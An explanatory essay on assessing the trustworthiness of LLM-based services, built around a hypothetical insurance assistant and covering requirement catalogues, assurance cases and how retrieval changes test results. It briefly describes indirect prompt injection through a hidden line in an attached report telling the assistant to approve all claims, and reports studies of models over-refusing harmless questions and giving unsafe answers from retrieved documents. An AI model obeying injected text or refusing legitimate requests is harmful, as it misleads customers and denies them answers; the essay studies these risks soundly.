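# Assessing the trustworthiness of LLM-based services: how evidence about the model and the workflow is combined

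## What an LLM-based service is and what a trustworthiness assessment asks

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Organisations usually combine the model with written instructions, a document search, links to other software, filters, automatic checks and sometimes a person who reviews part of the output before they offer it to customers. An LLM-based service is this whole package, offered by one party for another to use. The workflow is everything in the package except the model, including the order in which the parts run.

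In a trustworthiness assessment, an assessor judges whether a service has stated properties, such as reliability, security or fairness, in its intended use. The assessor reasons to a verdict from evidence such as test scores, inspection findings and logs. The best-known tests for LLM-based services evaluate the model on its own, but customers use the model only through a workflow. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of 6,003 public workflows on the automation platform n8n, describes behaviour as the joint product of the model, the workflow's structure, external tools, control logic and human oversight. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of LLM systems that act through tools, concludes that assessors have to examine the whole system, partly because tools open routes of attack that ordinary safety tests of a model do not cover.

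### One question to an insurer's assistant

In a hypothetical but realistic example, an insurer lets customers type questions about their policies to an assistant. The insurer bought the assistant from a software firm, which built it around another company's model. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found nearly two-thirds of them already using generative AI, with heavy reliance on outside suppliers (EIOPA, 2026). Customer-facing applications such as chatbots made up 36 percent of the use cases, though most of these were still trials, according to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary of the results by the law firm DLA Piper.

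A customer tells the assistant that a pipe burst under her kitchen while she was away for six weeks, and asks whether her home policy will pay for a new floor. Her policy covers water damage in general, but an amendment from her last renewal removes that cover once the home has been empty for more than thirty days. The right answer therefore depends on the day the pipe burst, and the assistant should tell her that.

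Her message first passes through a filter, a program that inspects incoming or outgoing text and blocks or alters whatever matches a rule. This one looks for abuse and for attempts to override the assistant's instructions. It can block a harmless message or miss a harmful one. For example, if she attaches a plumber's report in which somebody has hidden a line telling the assistant to approve all claims, the filter may miss the line and the model may act on it as though the insurer had written it. This attack is usually called indirect prompt injection, and it works because a model receives both data and instructions as text.

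Next the assistant uses a tool to find her policy. A tool is outside software that the service can call, such as a database, a calculator or a payment system. The Model Context Protocol, which *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes, is a standard interface for connecting tools to models. Lookups can go wrong. *Introducing Axlerod* (2026) reports a test of 1,200 queries that developers ran on Axlerod, their chatbot for independent insurance agents. It answered 93.18 percent correctly overall but only 80.7 percent when the task was to identify a policy number, its worst result. Most of those errors occurred because customers had common names. In the invented case, such an error would give the customer an accurate account of a stranger's policy, which is a privacy breach as well as a wrong answer.

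Once the policy is identified, the assistant searches the insurer's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and 38 percent of the insurers in EIOPA's survey use it. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the insurer's data; 21 percent do that, and 27 percent do neither. RAG lets the insurer supply current documents without altering the model, but the search can return last year's wording, or find the general clause on water damage but miss the amendment.

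Then the model drafts a reply. It may invent a term that no document contains (a hallucination, the risk that EIOPA's respondents cited most often), or it may have the right clause in front of it and misapply it, which is less well known and harder to spot. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of models on insurance claims, scores the separate rules behind a decision as well as the decision itself. One rule covers whether an expense falls under a contractual exclusion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got it wrong in 44.00 percent of the property cases where it mattered. Some cases would have counted as successes if only final decisions were scored, because the model made some rule error but still reached the correct decision. Among those cases, the rate was almost the same, at 43.91 percent.

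An automatic checker now examines the draft. In the invented assistant, this is an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of another. It splits the answer into single statements and marks each one 1 if the retrieved text supports it and 0 if it does not, following a grading procedure from *INSEva* (2025), a Chinese insurance benchmark. This catches made-up terms but not a bad search, because the checker compares the draft only with the passages the search returned. If those came from last year's wording, a false answer can get a perfect score. The procedure also does not penalise an answer for leaving out the thirty-day limit, so *INSEva* scores completeness separately.

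Drafts with too many unsupported statements go to a human reviewer, who can correct them but may approve them uncorrected when busy. A bigger problem is that the reviewer never sees the drafts the checker passed. EIOPA's insurers describe strong human oversight, whereas only a small fraction of the n8n workflows include explicit human approval. These findings can both be right, because the first comes from regulated firms reporting on themselves and the second from templates shared by hobbyists or small businesses.

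Suppose the search misses the amendment. The model summarises the passages faithfully, the checker correctly finds every statement supported, the reviewer never receives the case, and the customer is told that her floor is covered without condition. Only the search failed, and the other three parts worked as designed. This is the basic reason why good results for the parts do not by themselves establish a good result for the service.

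### Who supplies what to whom

The insurer is likely to have to answer to the customer for that mistake. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses bear the cost when their chatbots invent answers that sound like policy. It is less clear who should ultimately bear the loss. *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that it is still unsettled who pays for a wrong coverage answer. Hinton interviewed the head of Liberate, a firm whose AI agents answer calls, emails and texts for more than 70 insurers and brokers. Part of the difficulty is that several firms contributed to the answer.

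*Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain based on interviews with 71 practitioners. For the assistant, the chain starts with a data supplier, which sells text and labels to a model developer. The developer uses them to train a model and provides it to the software firm, or service builder, which uses the model to build the assistant. The insurer adds its own policy documents and reviewers, then provides the assistant to policyholders, who are the end users. The developer, the builder and the insurer are therefore each a consumer in one transaction and a provider in the next. In real chains, a separate firm may fine-tune the model between developer and builder, one company may occupy several positions, and the insurer may send some of its own data back up the chain for fine-tuning.

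The double role matters for evidence because each of these three firms has to vouch for something it made only in part. The builder can test the model by querying it, but it depends on the developer to disclose facts about the training data. The insurer is one step further from the developer, and it also changes what it bought by running the search on its own thirty years of policy wordings. The builder's test results from sample documents do not show how the search will behave on those wordings. Balayn and colleagues found that, at some of these points in the supply chain, firms rely on a supplier without fully trusting it, because they lack the knowledge or bargaining power to do anything else.

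### Trust and trustworthiness

That finding makes sense only if we distinguish trust, which is an attitude somebody holds towards a service, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the service. In the organisational psychology that Balayn and colleagues draw on, trust involves a trustor, a trustee and an activity, and the trustor expects something good while being uncertain and exposed to harm. The activity is easy to forget, but trust can vary with it. For example, a policyholder may sensibly trust the assistant to tell her when her premium is due but not to interpret an exclusion.

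Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the service's trustworthiness. A customer who accepts the unconditional yes about her floor trusts too much, and one who ignores a correct reply and waits forty minutes on the phone trusts too little. A survey of happy users is therefore evidence about trust but only weak evidence about trustworthiness, because most of them cannot tell whether the answers they received were right.

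The literature often conflates trust and trustworthiness. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers and collects 18 definitions of one or the other. Six of the 18 build on a 1995 model of trust within organisations, which bases trust on the trustee's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability applies well enough to software, but benevolence does not, and one of the collected papers warns that applying it to technology treats a product as a person.

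Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection to treating trustworthiness as a quality of a service. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, they argue that it arises from relations among designers, institutions and the people affected, and is not an inherent feature of a technical system. This seems right about models, since the same model can serve well in one office and badly in another. The objection is weaker against a service assessed for a stated use, because the assessor then also examines the reviewers, the documents and the intended customers. Part of it still holds, because someone has to decide which properties count and how much of each is enough, and no test settles that.

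### Which properties

Assessors break trustworthiness into several properties rather than assessing it as a single quantity. For the insurer's assistant, the usual properties can be stated as fairly concrete questions.

| Property | What it asks of the assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Reliability | Does it answer policy questions correctly, and go on doing so from day to day? |
| Robustness | Does the answer hold up when the customer misspells words or describes an unusual case? |
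| Security | Can an outsider steer it, for instance with text hidden in an attachment? |
| Privacy | Do other customers' details stay out of the reply? |
| Fairness | Do customers who write in a second language get equally good answers? |
| Safety | Does it avoid harmful or illegal output? |
| Transparency | Can the customer learn that software wrote the reply, and which clause it rests on? |

Published lists overlap with this one and with each other, but they differ. *TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets out principles for eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Its benchmark, run on 16 models, tests the first six. HELM, an earlier benchmark summarised in *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024), has seven measures, which include calibration and efficiency but not privacy. The *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics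 for Trustworthy AI*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is broader. It covers anything from software to staff training that helps an AI system respect the OECD's principles, and its objectives include environmental sustainability and human agency. Papademas and colleagues sorted the 938 tools in the catalogue in July 2025 and found that transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability or digital security.

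Transparency is also the most frequent term in the count by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, and it is one of the two dimensions that *TrustLLM* does not test. This is presumably because transparency depends largely on what a provider discloses, which can't be determined by questioning a model. Some properties need to be tested and others checked in documents, so an assessment that relies only on benchmarks will tend to omit those that require documents, without anyone deciding to.

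Agreeing on a property's name would not be enough either, because the same name can cover different measurements. Jin (2024), who reworked the *TrustLLM* software at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists how the benchmark scores each dimension. The share of prompts that a model refuses to answer is a measure in four of the six: safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. Refusing is often right in those tests but usually wrong for the insurer's assistant, because a customer with a ruined kitchen needs an answer. Huang and colleagues also found that some models refused harmless requests because they mistook them for harmful ones. Jin traced some discrepancies with the published results to errors in the benchmark's data and code. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Zhang, Li and King (2026) complain that people often invoke trustworthiness but rarely define it in measurable terms.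 An assessment can avoid this problem by stating the measurement and the pass mark next to each property it names.

An insurer deciding whether to adopt the assistant therefore needs to find out three things. The first is whether the assessor examined the model, the builder's demonstration version, or the assistant in the exact configuration customers will use, meaning the versions and settings of the model and workflow. The second is how the assessor combined the results for the model with those for the workflow. If the model often misapplies exclusions and a checker catches some of the errors, there is no obvious formula for combining the two results. The third is whether the insurer will receive a score, a set of documents or a signed certificate, and how far it can check what it receives against the service it is running.

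## How an assessment is structured: requirement catalogues and assurance arguments

Assessors usually use one of two methods. With a requirement catalogue, the assessor works through a prepared list of risks and requirements, recording how the service meets each one that applies. With an assurance case, the provider argues in writing that the service is acceptable for a stated use, and the assessor looks for weaknesses in the argument. Either would suit the insurer's assistant. The methods differ most in how they get from evidence that the model and the search each work to the conclusion that the assistant works. That step matters because the customer with the burst pipe got a wrong answer even though the model had done its own job correctly.

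### The Fraunhofer catalogue, step by step

The main example of a catalogue is *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German institute for applied research on AI. It is the English version of a German original from July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The catalogue was written for machine learning in general, with examples such as pedestrian detection and credit decisions. Developers can use it to build an application, and assessors can use it to examine one.

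An assessment begins with a profile that describes what the application does, where it will run and what it consists of. Poretschkin and colleagues separate the model from the AI component, which is the model plus the steps that prepare its input and process its output. The embedding is the ordinary software around the component that calls it, monitors it and shows its results to users. The AI application is the whole path from input to output in a given context, and the assessor judges the application, not the model. In the insurer's assistant, the embedding corresponds to most of the workflow but includes only software. The human reviewer is covered under a separate heading, autonomy and control.

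The assessor also has to draw the application's outer boundary. In a self-driving car, software that checks the pedestrian detector's output for consistency belongs to the application, while route planning does not. By the same reasoning, the assistant's checker is inside the boundary and the insurer's payment system is outside it.

Next the assessor rates the damage a failure could do as low, medium or high in each of six dimensions: reliability, data protection, fairness, transparency, safety and security, and autonomy and control. The last of these covers how control is divided between people and software. A dimension rated low is not assessed further. Reliability can never be rated low, because if an application's mistakes did no harm, a random generator could replace it. For the assistant, reliability and data protection would probably both rate high, since a wrong answer can cost a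 customer thousands of euros and a wrong lookup can expose someone else's policy.

The dimensions contain 19 risk areas in total. Reliability has five, which cover ordinary inputs, disturbed or manipulated inputs, inputs outside the intended use, the application's estimate of its own uncertainty, and change over time. In each area, the assessor identifies the risks that matter for the application, decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, and turns that decision into criteria.

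Poretschkin and colleagues set no pass marks, because a threshold that suits one application would be too low or too strict for another. Errors that are acceptable in a program that suggests how to complete handwritten words would be unacceptable in one that verifies signatures on contracts. Whoever applies the catalogue therefore chooses the metric and target range, and has to justify both. For the assistant, a criterion might be that in a test on exclusions, no more than one answer in 200 describes something as covered when it is not.

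The assessor has so far worked down from broad dimensions to criteria, and the rest of the procedure goes back up. The developer documents the measures it has taken, sorted by whether they apply to the data, the AI component, the embedding or the running operation. For the assistant, the developer might remove superseded wordings from the document store, test the model on exclusions, add the checker, and have staff read a sample of real conversations every month. The developer then uses these measures and their test results to argue that the application meets the criteria. The assessor judges each risk area, then each dimension, and finally the application as a whole.

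The assessor deals with conflicts between dimensions in that last judgement. Keeping complete logs of conversations, for example, makes wrong answers easier to trace but puts more customer data at risk. An assessor can work only from the developer's documents or run independent tests, which Poretschkin and colleagues count as stronger assurance.

Unless it states otherwise, the catalogue assumes an application with a single AI component, which is a major restriction for LLM-based services. An assessor can examine several components separately, but according to a note in the catalogue, it does not address how they interact. The insurer's assistant has two language models, one that drafts and one that checks, and its document search may well use a third learned model to match questions with passages.

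### What a foundation model changes

The institute later extended the procedure to foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. LLMs are the best-known kind. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) keeps the catalogue's steps but treats the model as a source of extra risks, some of which need their own measures.

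They argue that an assessor can show a particular application of a foundation model to be trustworthy, but not the model in general. Assessors verify an application with a collection of test results, and no collection could cover an open-ended set of tasks. How to trade fairness against accuracy and how much harm an error does also depend on the application. For example, recognising people in camera images carries far less risk when it switches on a porch light than when it helps a driverless train run safely.

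This seems right as an argument against a general seal of approval for models, but results about the model can still be useful. Mock and colleagues themselves rely on them when a developer is choosing which model to build on.

The table below applies their list of risks to the insurer's assistant. The last two columns adapt their advice to the example.

| Dimension | Risk that comes with the model | What the builder can do in the application | What to test, and where |
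| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Invented or outdated statements | Search current policy documents; check drafts against them | Model: public benchmarks. Application: questions on the insurer's own wordings |
| Fairness | Stereotypes from the training data | Filter outputs; choose any fine-tuning data with care | Model: fairness benchmarks. Application: the same question from different kinds of customer |
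| Safety and security | Manipulation through hostile input | Apply ordinary IT security; filter inputs; limit what tools can do | Application: attacks with the tools connected |
| Data protection | Repetition of memorised or previously entered data | Restrict the data that reaches the model | Model: attempts to extract training data. Application: attempts to reach another customer's policy |
| Transparency | Invented justifications | Show the clause itself; tell customers that software wrote the reply | Model: the developer's documentation. Application: whether customers can follow the answer |
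| Autonomy and control | Blind trust in a confident tone | Send doubtful cases to a reviewer | Application only, with real reviewers and customers |

Containment has drawbacks. A document search makes up for the limits of a model's training data, but the answer then depends on the search. Mock and colleagues point out this trade-off for external systems generally. Fine-tuning on skewed data can make an application discriminate even if the original model did not have that bias. The builder still has to test the application even if the model's developer has already taken measures such as training the model to refuse certain requests.

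The tests take place at different stages. When choosing a model, the builder can compare candidates on public benchmarks, including ones that measure how performance differs between ethnic groups or between men and women. During development, the builder needs to test on its own data, because a model that summarises general texts well may do worse on legal texts or tenders, where a human would also need background knowledge to see what matters. Some tests have to continue after launch because documents, outside systems and the model can change.

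Much then depends on whether the test data cover the intended use. A pedestrian detector can score almost perfectly on images that contain no pedestrians, and the assistant could do equally well on questions in which nobody leaves home for more than thirty days.

When dimensions conflict, Mock and colleagues suggest using a weighted sum of metrics, with weights that reflect the application's risks. They do not specify the weights, and their argument implies that they could not, because the weights depend on how the application is used.

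Fraunhofer IAIS does not seem to have issued a newer edition of the catalogue, which it called a gold standard in a press release (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2025). In July 2026 the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, published a draft framework for assessing trustworthy AI and invited comments until the end of August, according to *A5* (2026), a notice by the security firm usd. The draft addresses providers and operators along the whole supply chain, so it would cover both the builder and the insurer. The BSI has also published a catalogue of test criteria for AI in finance, which is probably closer to the insurer's needs than a general catalogue. The consultancy d-fine introduces it on its page *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*.

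### Catalogues organised by phase and by method

*Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2025) organises its catalogue of 21 controls by the phases of a system's life, with eight for data collection, five for training and eight for evaluation. The assessor selects properties, picks the matching controls, uses them to collect evidence and then evaluates that evidence. In the worked example, a system that outlines tumours in MRI scans, the control on data diversity passes if the scans come from at least three equipment makers and include three specified scan types.

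Tying controls to phases helps an assessor find the phase in which a problem arose. Several of the evaluation controls, though, concern whether the developers evaluated the system properly, not whether it performed well. In the MRI example, the controls on baselines and performance measures are met once the evidence shows that the developers compared their model with a baseline, apparently regardless of the result.

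The bigger problem for an LLM-based service is that no control examines the running workflow. Both controls linked to privacy belong to data collection, so an assessor could complete them without discovering that the assistant sometimes opens the wrong customer's policy. The builder would also struggle to carry out many of the data and training controls, because the model developer holds the data. The assessor finally combines the outcomes into a positive or negative decision, but Anisetti and colleagues give no rule for doing so.

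A Swiss scheme, described in *AI Assessment in Practice*, goes into more technical detail. Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed it with the certification company CertX after analysing 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. The scheme starts from objectives, for example that the applicant should define metrics for performance and reliability. Each objective has means of compliance, such as stating the expected performance on test data and justifying the choice of metrics. Some of these call for technical methods, which are algorithms that test or explain a model. The team identified 95 such methods and selected 50 for trials, based on their relevance, running time, computing requirements and need for information about the model.

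The Fraunhofer catalogue largely leaves users to work out this chain from requirement to algorithm themselves. Forster and colleagues' scheme is also uneven. By the published count, 62 of its 139 objectives concern human oversight, an area where they themselves report a lack of established methods and metrics. Fairness and data privacy had yet to be added. They tried the scheme on two image-recognition systems, one for skin lesions and one for vehicles on construction sites, and expect LLMs to need new requirements and methods. The insurer could copy the structure, but it would have to find many of the tests elsewhere.

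### Assurance cases

Assurance cases come from industries where accidents can kill people. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted them after disasters in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

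The change accompanied a different style of regulation, in which regulators set goals and operators had to show how they met them. Operators know their own systems best, and detailed rules lag behind fast-changing industries. That reasoning carries over easily to AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases have become prominent in the safety policies of leading AI developers. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, and a provider can write assurance cases about security or reliability in the same way.

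*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of an assurance case in terms of the Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used way of drawing such cases. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. A strategy is the reasoning by which smaller claims support a larger one. Evidence, such as a test result or a specification, supports the lowest-level claims. Context and assumptions set the conditions under which a claim should hold. The notation also has a mark for claims that the writer has not yet developed, so that readers can see the gaps.

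A small case for the insurer's assistant could look like this, with invented evidence:

- Top claim: the assistant tells home policyholders correctly whether their policy covers a loss, or passes the question to a person.
  - Context: one named configuration, private home policies, written questions, and no more than one false promise of cover in 200 answers.
  - Model claim: given the question and every clause that applies, the model works out the cover correctly. Evidence: test questions with all the clauses supplied.
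  - Lookup claim (workflow): the assistant opens the right customer's policy. Evidence: a test with many customers who share a name.
  - Search claim (workflow): the search returns every clause that applies, including amendments. Evidence: a test on the insurer's own documents.
  - Review claim (workflow): the checker and the reviewer stop drafts that the documents do not support. Evidence: drafts with planted errors.
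  - Joining claim: if the model claim and the three workflow claims hold, the top claim holds. Evidence: a comparison of what each part assumes with what the other parts deliver, and tests of the whole assistant.

Test results for the components would include everything here except the joining claim. Suppose the builder tested the search by counting how often it returned at least one relevant clause. Both the search and the model score well, but the assistant still wrongly promises the customer a new floor, because the model's test assumed that every relevant clause was present and the search only had to find one. The tree at least makes this mismatch visible, since evidence that the search finds one or more relevant clauses does not support the claim that it finds every one.

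*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other AI systems that act physically, calls this problem cross-layer non-compositionality. Components that each pass verification can fail as a system because their assumptions or interfaces do not match. According to the survey, components meant as backups for each other may also share a dependency. The assistant's checker and its drafting model both depend on the search, so an assurance case would be wrong to count the checker as an independent safeguard.

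Reviewers challenge a case with defeaters, which are written reasons to doubt part of it. A rebutting defeater argues that a claim is false. Thirty logged conversations in which the assistant overlooked the thirty-day limit would rebut the search claim. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim but leaves open whether it is true. For example, the builder may have written its test questions from the same documents it used to tune the search. After a rebuttal, the builder has to fix the assistant or narrow the claim, whereas an undercutting defeater may only require better evidence.

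The claims can rest on different kinds of argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the kinds found in the literature. A comparative argument is that a system is no worse than some baseline, and for the insurer the natural baseline would be the staff who answer the phone. A capability-oriented argument rests on what the system cannot do. If the assistant has no access to the payment system, nobody needs to measure how often it would approve a false claim. This is often the easiest way for a builder to support a security claim, but the argument holds only as long as nobody gives the assistant that access.

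### The BIG argument as a whole-system version

Habli and colleagues criticize work on safety cases for advanced models for focusing almost entirely on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a bioweapon, without considering the settings in which people use the models. Work on safety cases for narrower AI has mostly been limited to one technical or legal problem in one application. Habli and colleagues propose the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, a template that tries to address both dangerous capabilities and the problems of specific applications.

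It has four modules. At the top, an ethics argument covers how to balance safety against other principles, including fairness, transparency and human autonomy, and who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. Below it, a system argument covers the complete system in its setting, including the people who operate it. The other two modules support the system argument with arguments about models, one for models trained for a specific purpose and one for general-purpose models. A link between these two covers specific-purpose models built on general-purpose ones.

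The system argument starts from hazards. In one example, a satellite looks for wildfires, and the hazards are that emergency services miss a real fire or go out to one that does not exist. Each hazard gets a measurable requirement. The service must identify 95 percent of the active fires in its images, and it must not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The developers then derive requirements for the AI model from these system requirements. The insurer's assistant has a similar pair of hazards, because it can promise cover that does not exist or deny cover that does. A developer who tests only for false promises will be tempted to make the assistant deny cover.

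The system argument must also show that the system stays safe outside its defined operating context, such as when a customer asks the assistant for legal advice about suing her plumber.

Habli and colleagues suggest that a builder could use the module for specific-purpose models to justify retrieval-augmented generation, since retrieval adapts a general model to a particular task. This is a little awkward for the insurer, because the builder made the search but the documents are the insurer's. If the builder writes the model module and the insurer writes the system module, the amendment from last year's renewal could easily be left out of both. The template does not prevent this, but it has an obvious place for the two firms to record who guarantees that the document store is complete.

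### Complete lists and persuasive arguments

An assessor can fill in every field of a catalogue and still have no guidance on how to combine the evidence. In the Fraunhofer procedure, the builder might document good results for the search, the model and the checker, each against a sensible criterion. The assessor would then write an overall assessment of reliability. The procedure does not require anyone to state that the model's test assumed complete clauses, and the catalogue offers no guidance on this because it covers only a single AI component.

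Poretschkin and colleagues have a partial answer. They define the object of assessment as the path from input to output in its context, so that assessors do not judge the model in isolation. An assessor who follows them would therefore set a criterion for the assistant's final answers and test those answers against it. They also say that the listed risks are not exhaustive and that users must add their own. They explain the missing thresholds by saying that any catalogue broad enough for both pedestrian detection and job applications has to leave the numbers to the user.

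I think this answer mostly works for failures that show up in a test of final answers, but it is weaker for rare failures. If only one customer in several hundred has both a long absence and a relevant amendment, a test of ordinary questions may contain no such case. To include one, somebody has to have thought about how the parts depend on each other.

An assurance case makes that thinking explicit, but it can be convincing and still wrong. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how safety cases can decay into paperwork that does little for safety. They also acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation; industries have adopted them largely because they look sensible.

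*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a summary of expert opinion, reports that experts are similarly divided over safety cases for advanced AI. Writing a case forces researchers to spell out their assumptions and consider rare failures. But someone asked to build an argument for safety has a motive to find one, and the finished document may reassure people more than it should.

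Review is supposed to catch this, but it often fails to. Yu and colleagues describe a standard process with four stages: understand the argument, check its form, check that it expresses enough to be judged, and then try to defeat it. A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to extract the argument from so much material may end up commenting on the presentation instead. They also usually know the system less well than the people who wrote the case.

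Yu and colleagues tested whether four language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, could help find defects. The models found some real ones, but they also invented problems and gave advice too general to use, so human reviewers still had to refine the results. Much stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

Proponents reply that a safety case is a way of thinking about risk, which the document only records, and that it goes wrong when organisations produce the document without doing the thinking. This is plausible but hard to test, because proponents can attribute any failed case to the organisation's mindset after the fact.

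Their more concrete remedies are better. The BIG argument attaches separate confidence arguments to critical points, for instance to explain why the developers believe they have found all the hazards. Defeaters record doubts and answers in writing, so an outsider can inspect them. Habli and colleagues also want the case to change as evidence from actual use arrives, which would at least provide a use for those thirty logged conversations.

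A provider can combine the two structures. The upward half of the Fraunhofer procedure is already an argument from measures to criteria, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a type of argument that infers safety from adherence to recognised standards. The assistant's builder could use a catalogue to check that it has not missed a dimension such as data protection, and write a claim tree for reliability, where the parts depend on each other most. It would still need evidence from the assistant as a whole to support the joining claim, and the insurer should ask to see that evidence first.

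## How the workflow changes what the model's test results mean

Most of the evidence the insurer receives will be about the model. Developers publish benchmark scores, system cards (reports on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests) and some account of how they trained it, and the assistant's builder can pass all of this on for free. Evidence about the assistant itself costs money to produce. The insurer therefore needs to know how much of the free evidence still holds once the builder has added a document search, tools, instructions and a checker. Several research groups have tested this by keeping the model fixed and changing the rest of the system.

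### What a result for the model establishes

A benchmark score describes how one version of a model answered one set of prompts, with particular settings and one scoring method. Changing any of these can change the score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in two formats, with and without a list of possible answers. One group of questions tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7 percent of the time with the list and 53.3 percent without it. Scores on a bias test also rose without the list, from 94.3 to 99.2 percent, but scores on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4 to 76.2 percent. The top model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 with the list to Claude Opus 4.6 without it.

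Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because a program can read a chosen letter but free text needs an LLM judge. Gringras does not separate the effect of scoring from the rest of the gap. The distinction hardly matters for the insurer, because its customers never supply a list of answers to choose from.

Scoring can affect results even when the format stays the same. When Jin reran the *TrustLLM* benchmark, the program that extracts answers sometimes failed because a model had ignored the formatting instructions, and results also changed when open models replaced OpenAI's as judges. Model settings can also affect results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and found that higher reasoning effort, which lets a model work longer before it answers, reduced accuracy in most runs.

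When a task involves acting, a published score reflects both the model and a workflow, because a model can't edit a file or query a database without software that carries out its requests. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in a software repair benchmark under a standard setup and 55.4 percent under Claude Code, its developer's own product. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that developers' published scores for Claude and Gemini models are two to four points higher than the same models' scores in open-source software. If a builder copies such a score into its sales documents, the score partly reflects somebody else's workflow.

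Disclosures about training are weaker evidence. If a developer states that it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, there is good reason to expect refusals in situations that resemble the training, but less reason to expect them when the same request arrives with five pages of documents attached.

### Documents

Adding documents can make a model much more reliable. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered 4 to 10 percent correctly on their own and 82 to 92 percent when given a document containing the answer. When useful passages were mixed with distracting ones, accuracy was only 20 to 33 percent. The assistant's searches will often return a similar mix, so a builder that tests the model with exactly the right clause supplied measures something close to its best-case accuracy.

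Giving a model documents can also make it less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a Bloomberg study, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered once on its own and once with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a classifier labelled the answers safe or unsafe. Eight models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 percent to 9.2 percent, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16.

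Dangerous material in Wikipedia accounts for only a small part of the increase. Just 5.3 percent of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. When Llama-3-8B received only safe documents, it still gave unsafe answers 7.9 percent of the time, and these made up 81.8 percent of all its unsafe answers. In a sample that An and colleagues read, the model sometimes repurposed harmless facts, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous knowledge of its own that it would have withheld without the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training is tied to answering questions directly and doesn't extend to requests to summarise sources.

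The first pattern could arise from the insurer's document store. If the store includes a staff guide to spotting staged water damage, a customer might get the assistant to turn the guide into instructions for staging such damage.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tried to separate the possible causes. They asked harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents included the answer. With on-topic documents that lacked the answer, three models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. One did so slightly more often, and Qwen-2.5-7B clearly more often. The models behaved most safely with random documents, so input length cannot be the main cause.

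These results support the warning about retrieval but weaken the claim that safe documents cause most of the harm. The studies may disagree partly because of how documents were classified as safe. An and colleagues marked a document as unsafe only when two language models agreed, so some documents labelled safe could have contained usable answers, although a manual check of a sample supported the labels. The two studies also used different models, and neither provides much evidence about the strongest current ones. The first used models from 2024 or earlier, and the second used only open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The effect is not inevitable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most robust model in the Bloomberg study, gave unsafe answers to only 0.7 percent of the questions when it had safe documents.

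A low rate of unsafe answers can be misleading. Gemma-7B appeared safe when given documents because it was bad at using them. It refused 22.2 percent of harmless questions whose answers were in the text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that is unwilling to help from one that cannot find the information. When they asked Phi-4 about a method for causing fatal car accidents, it refused for safety reasons. When they added documents about gardening, it replied only that the documents did not cover the subject, a refusal that would no longer apply once someone added a document that did.

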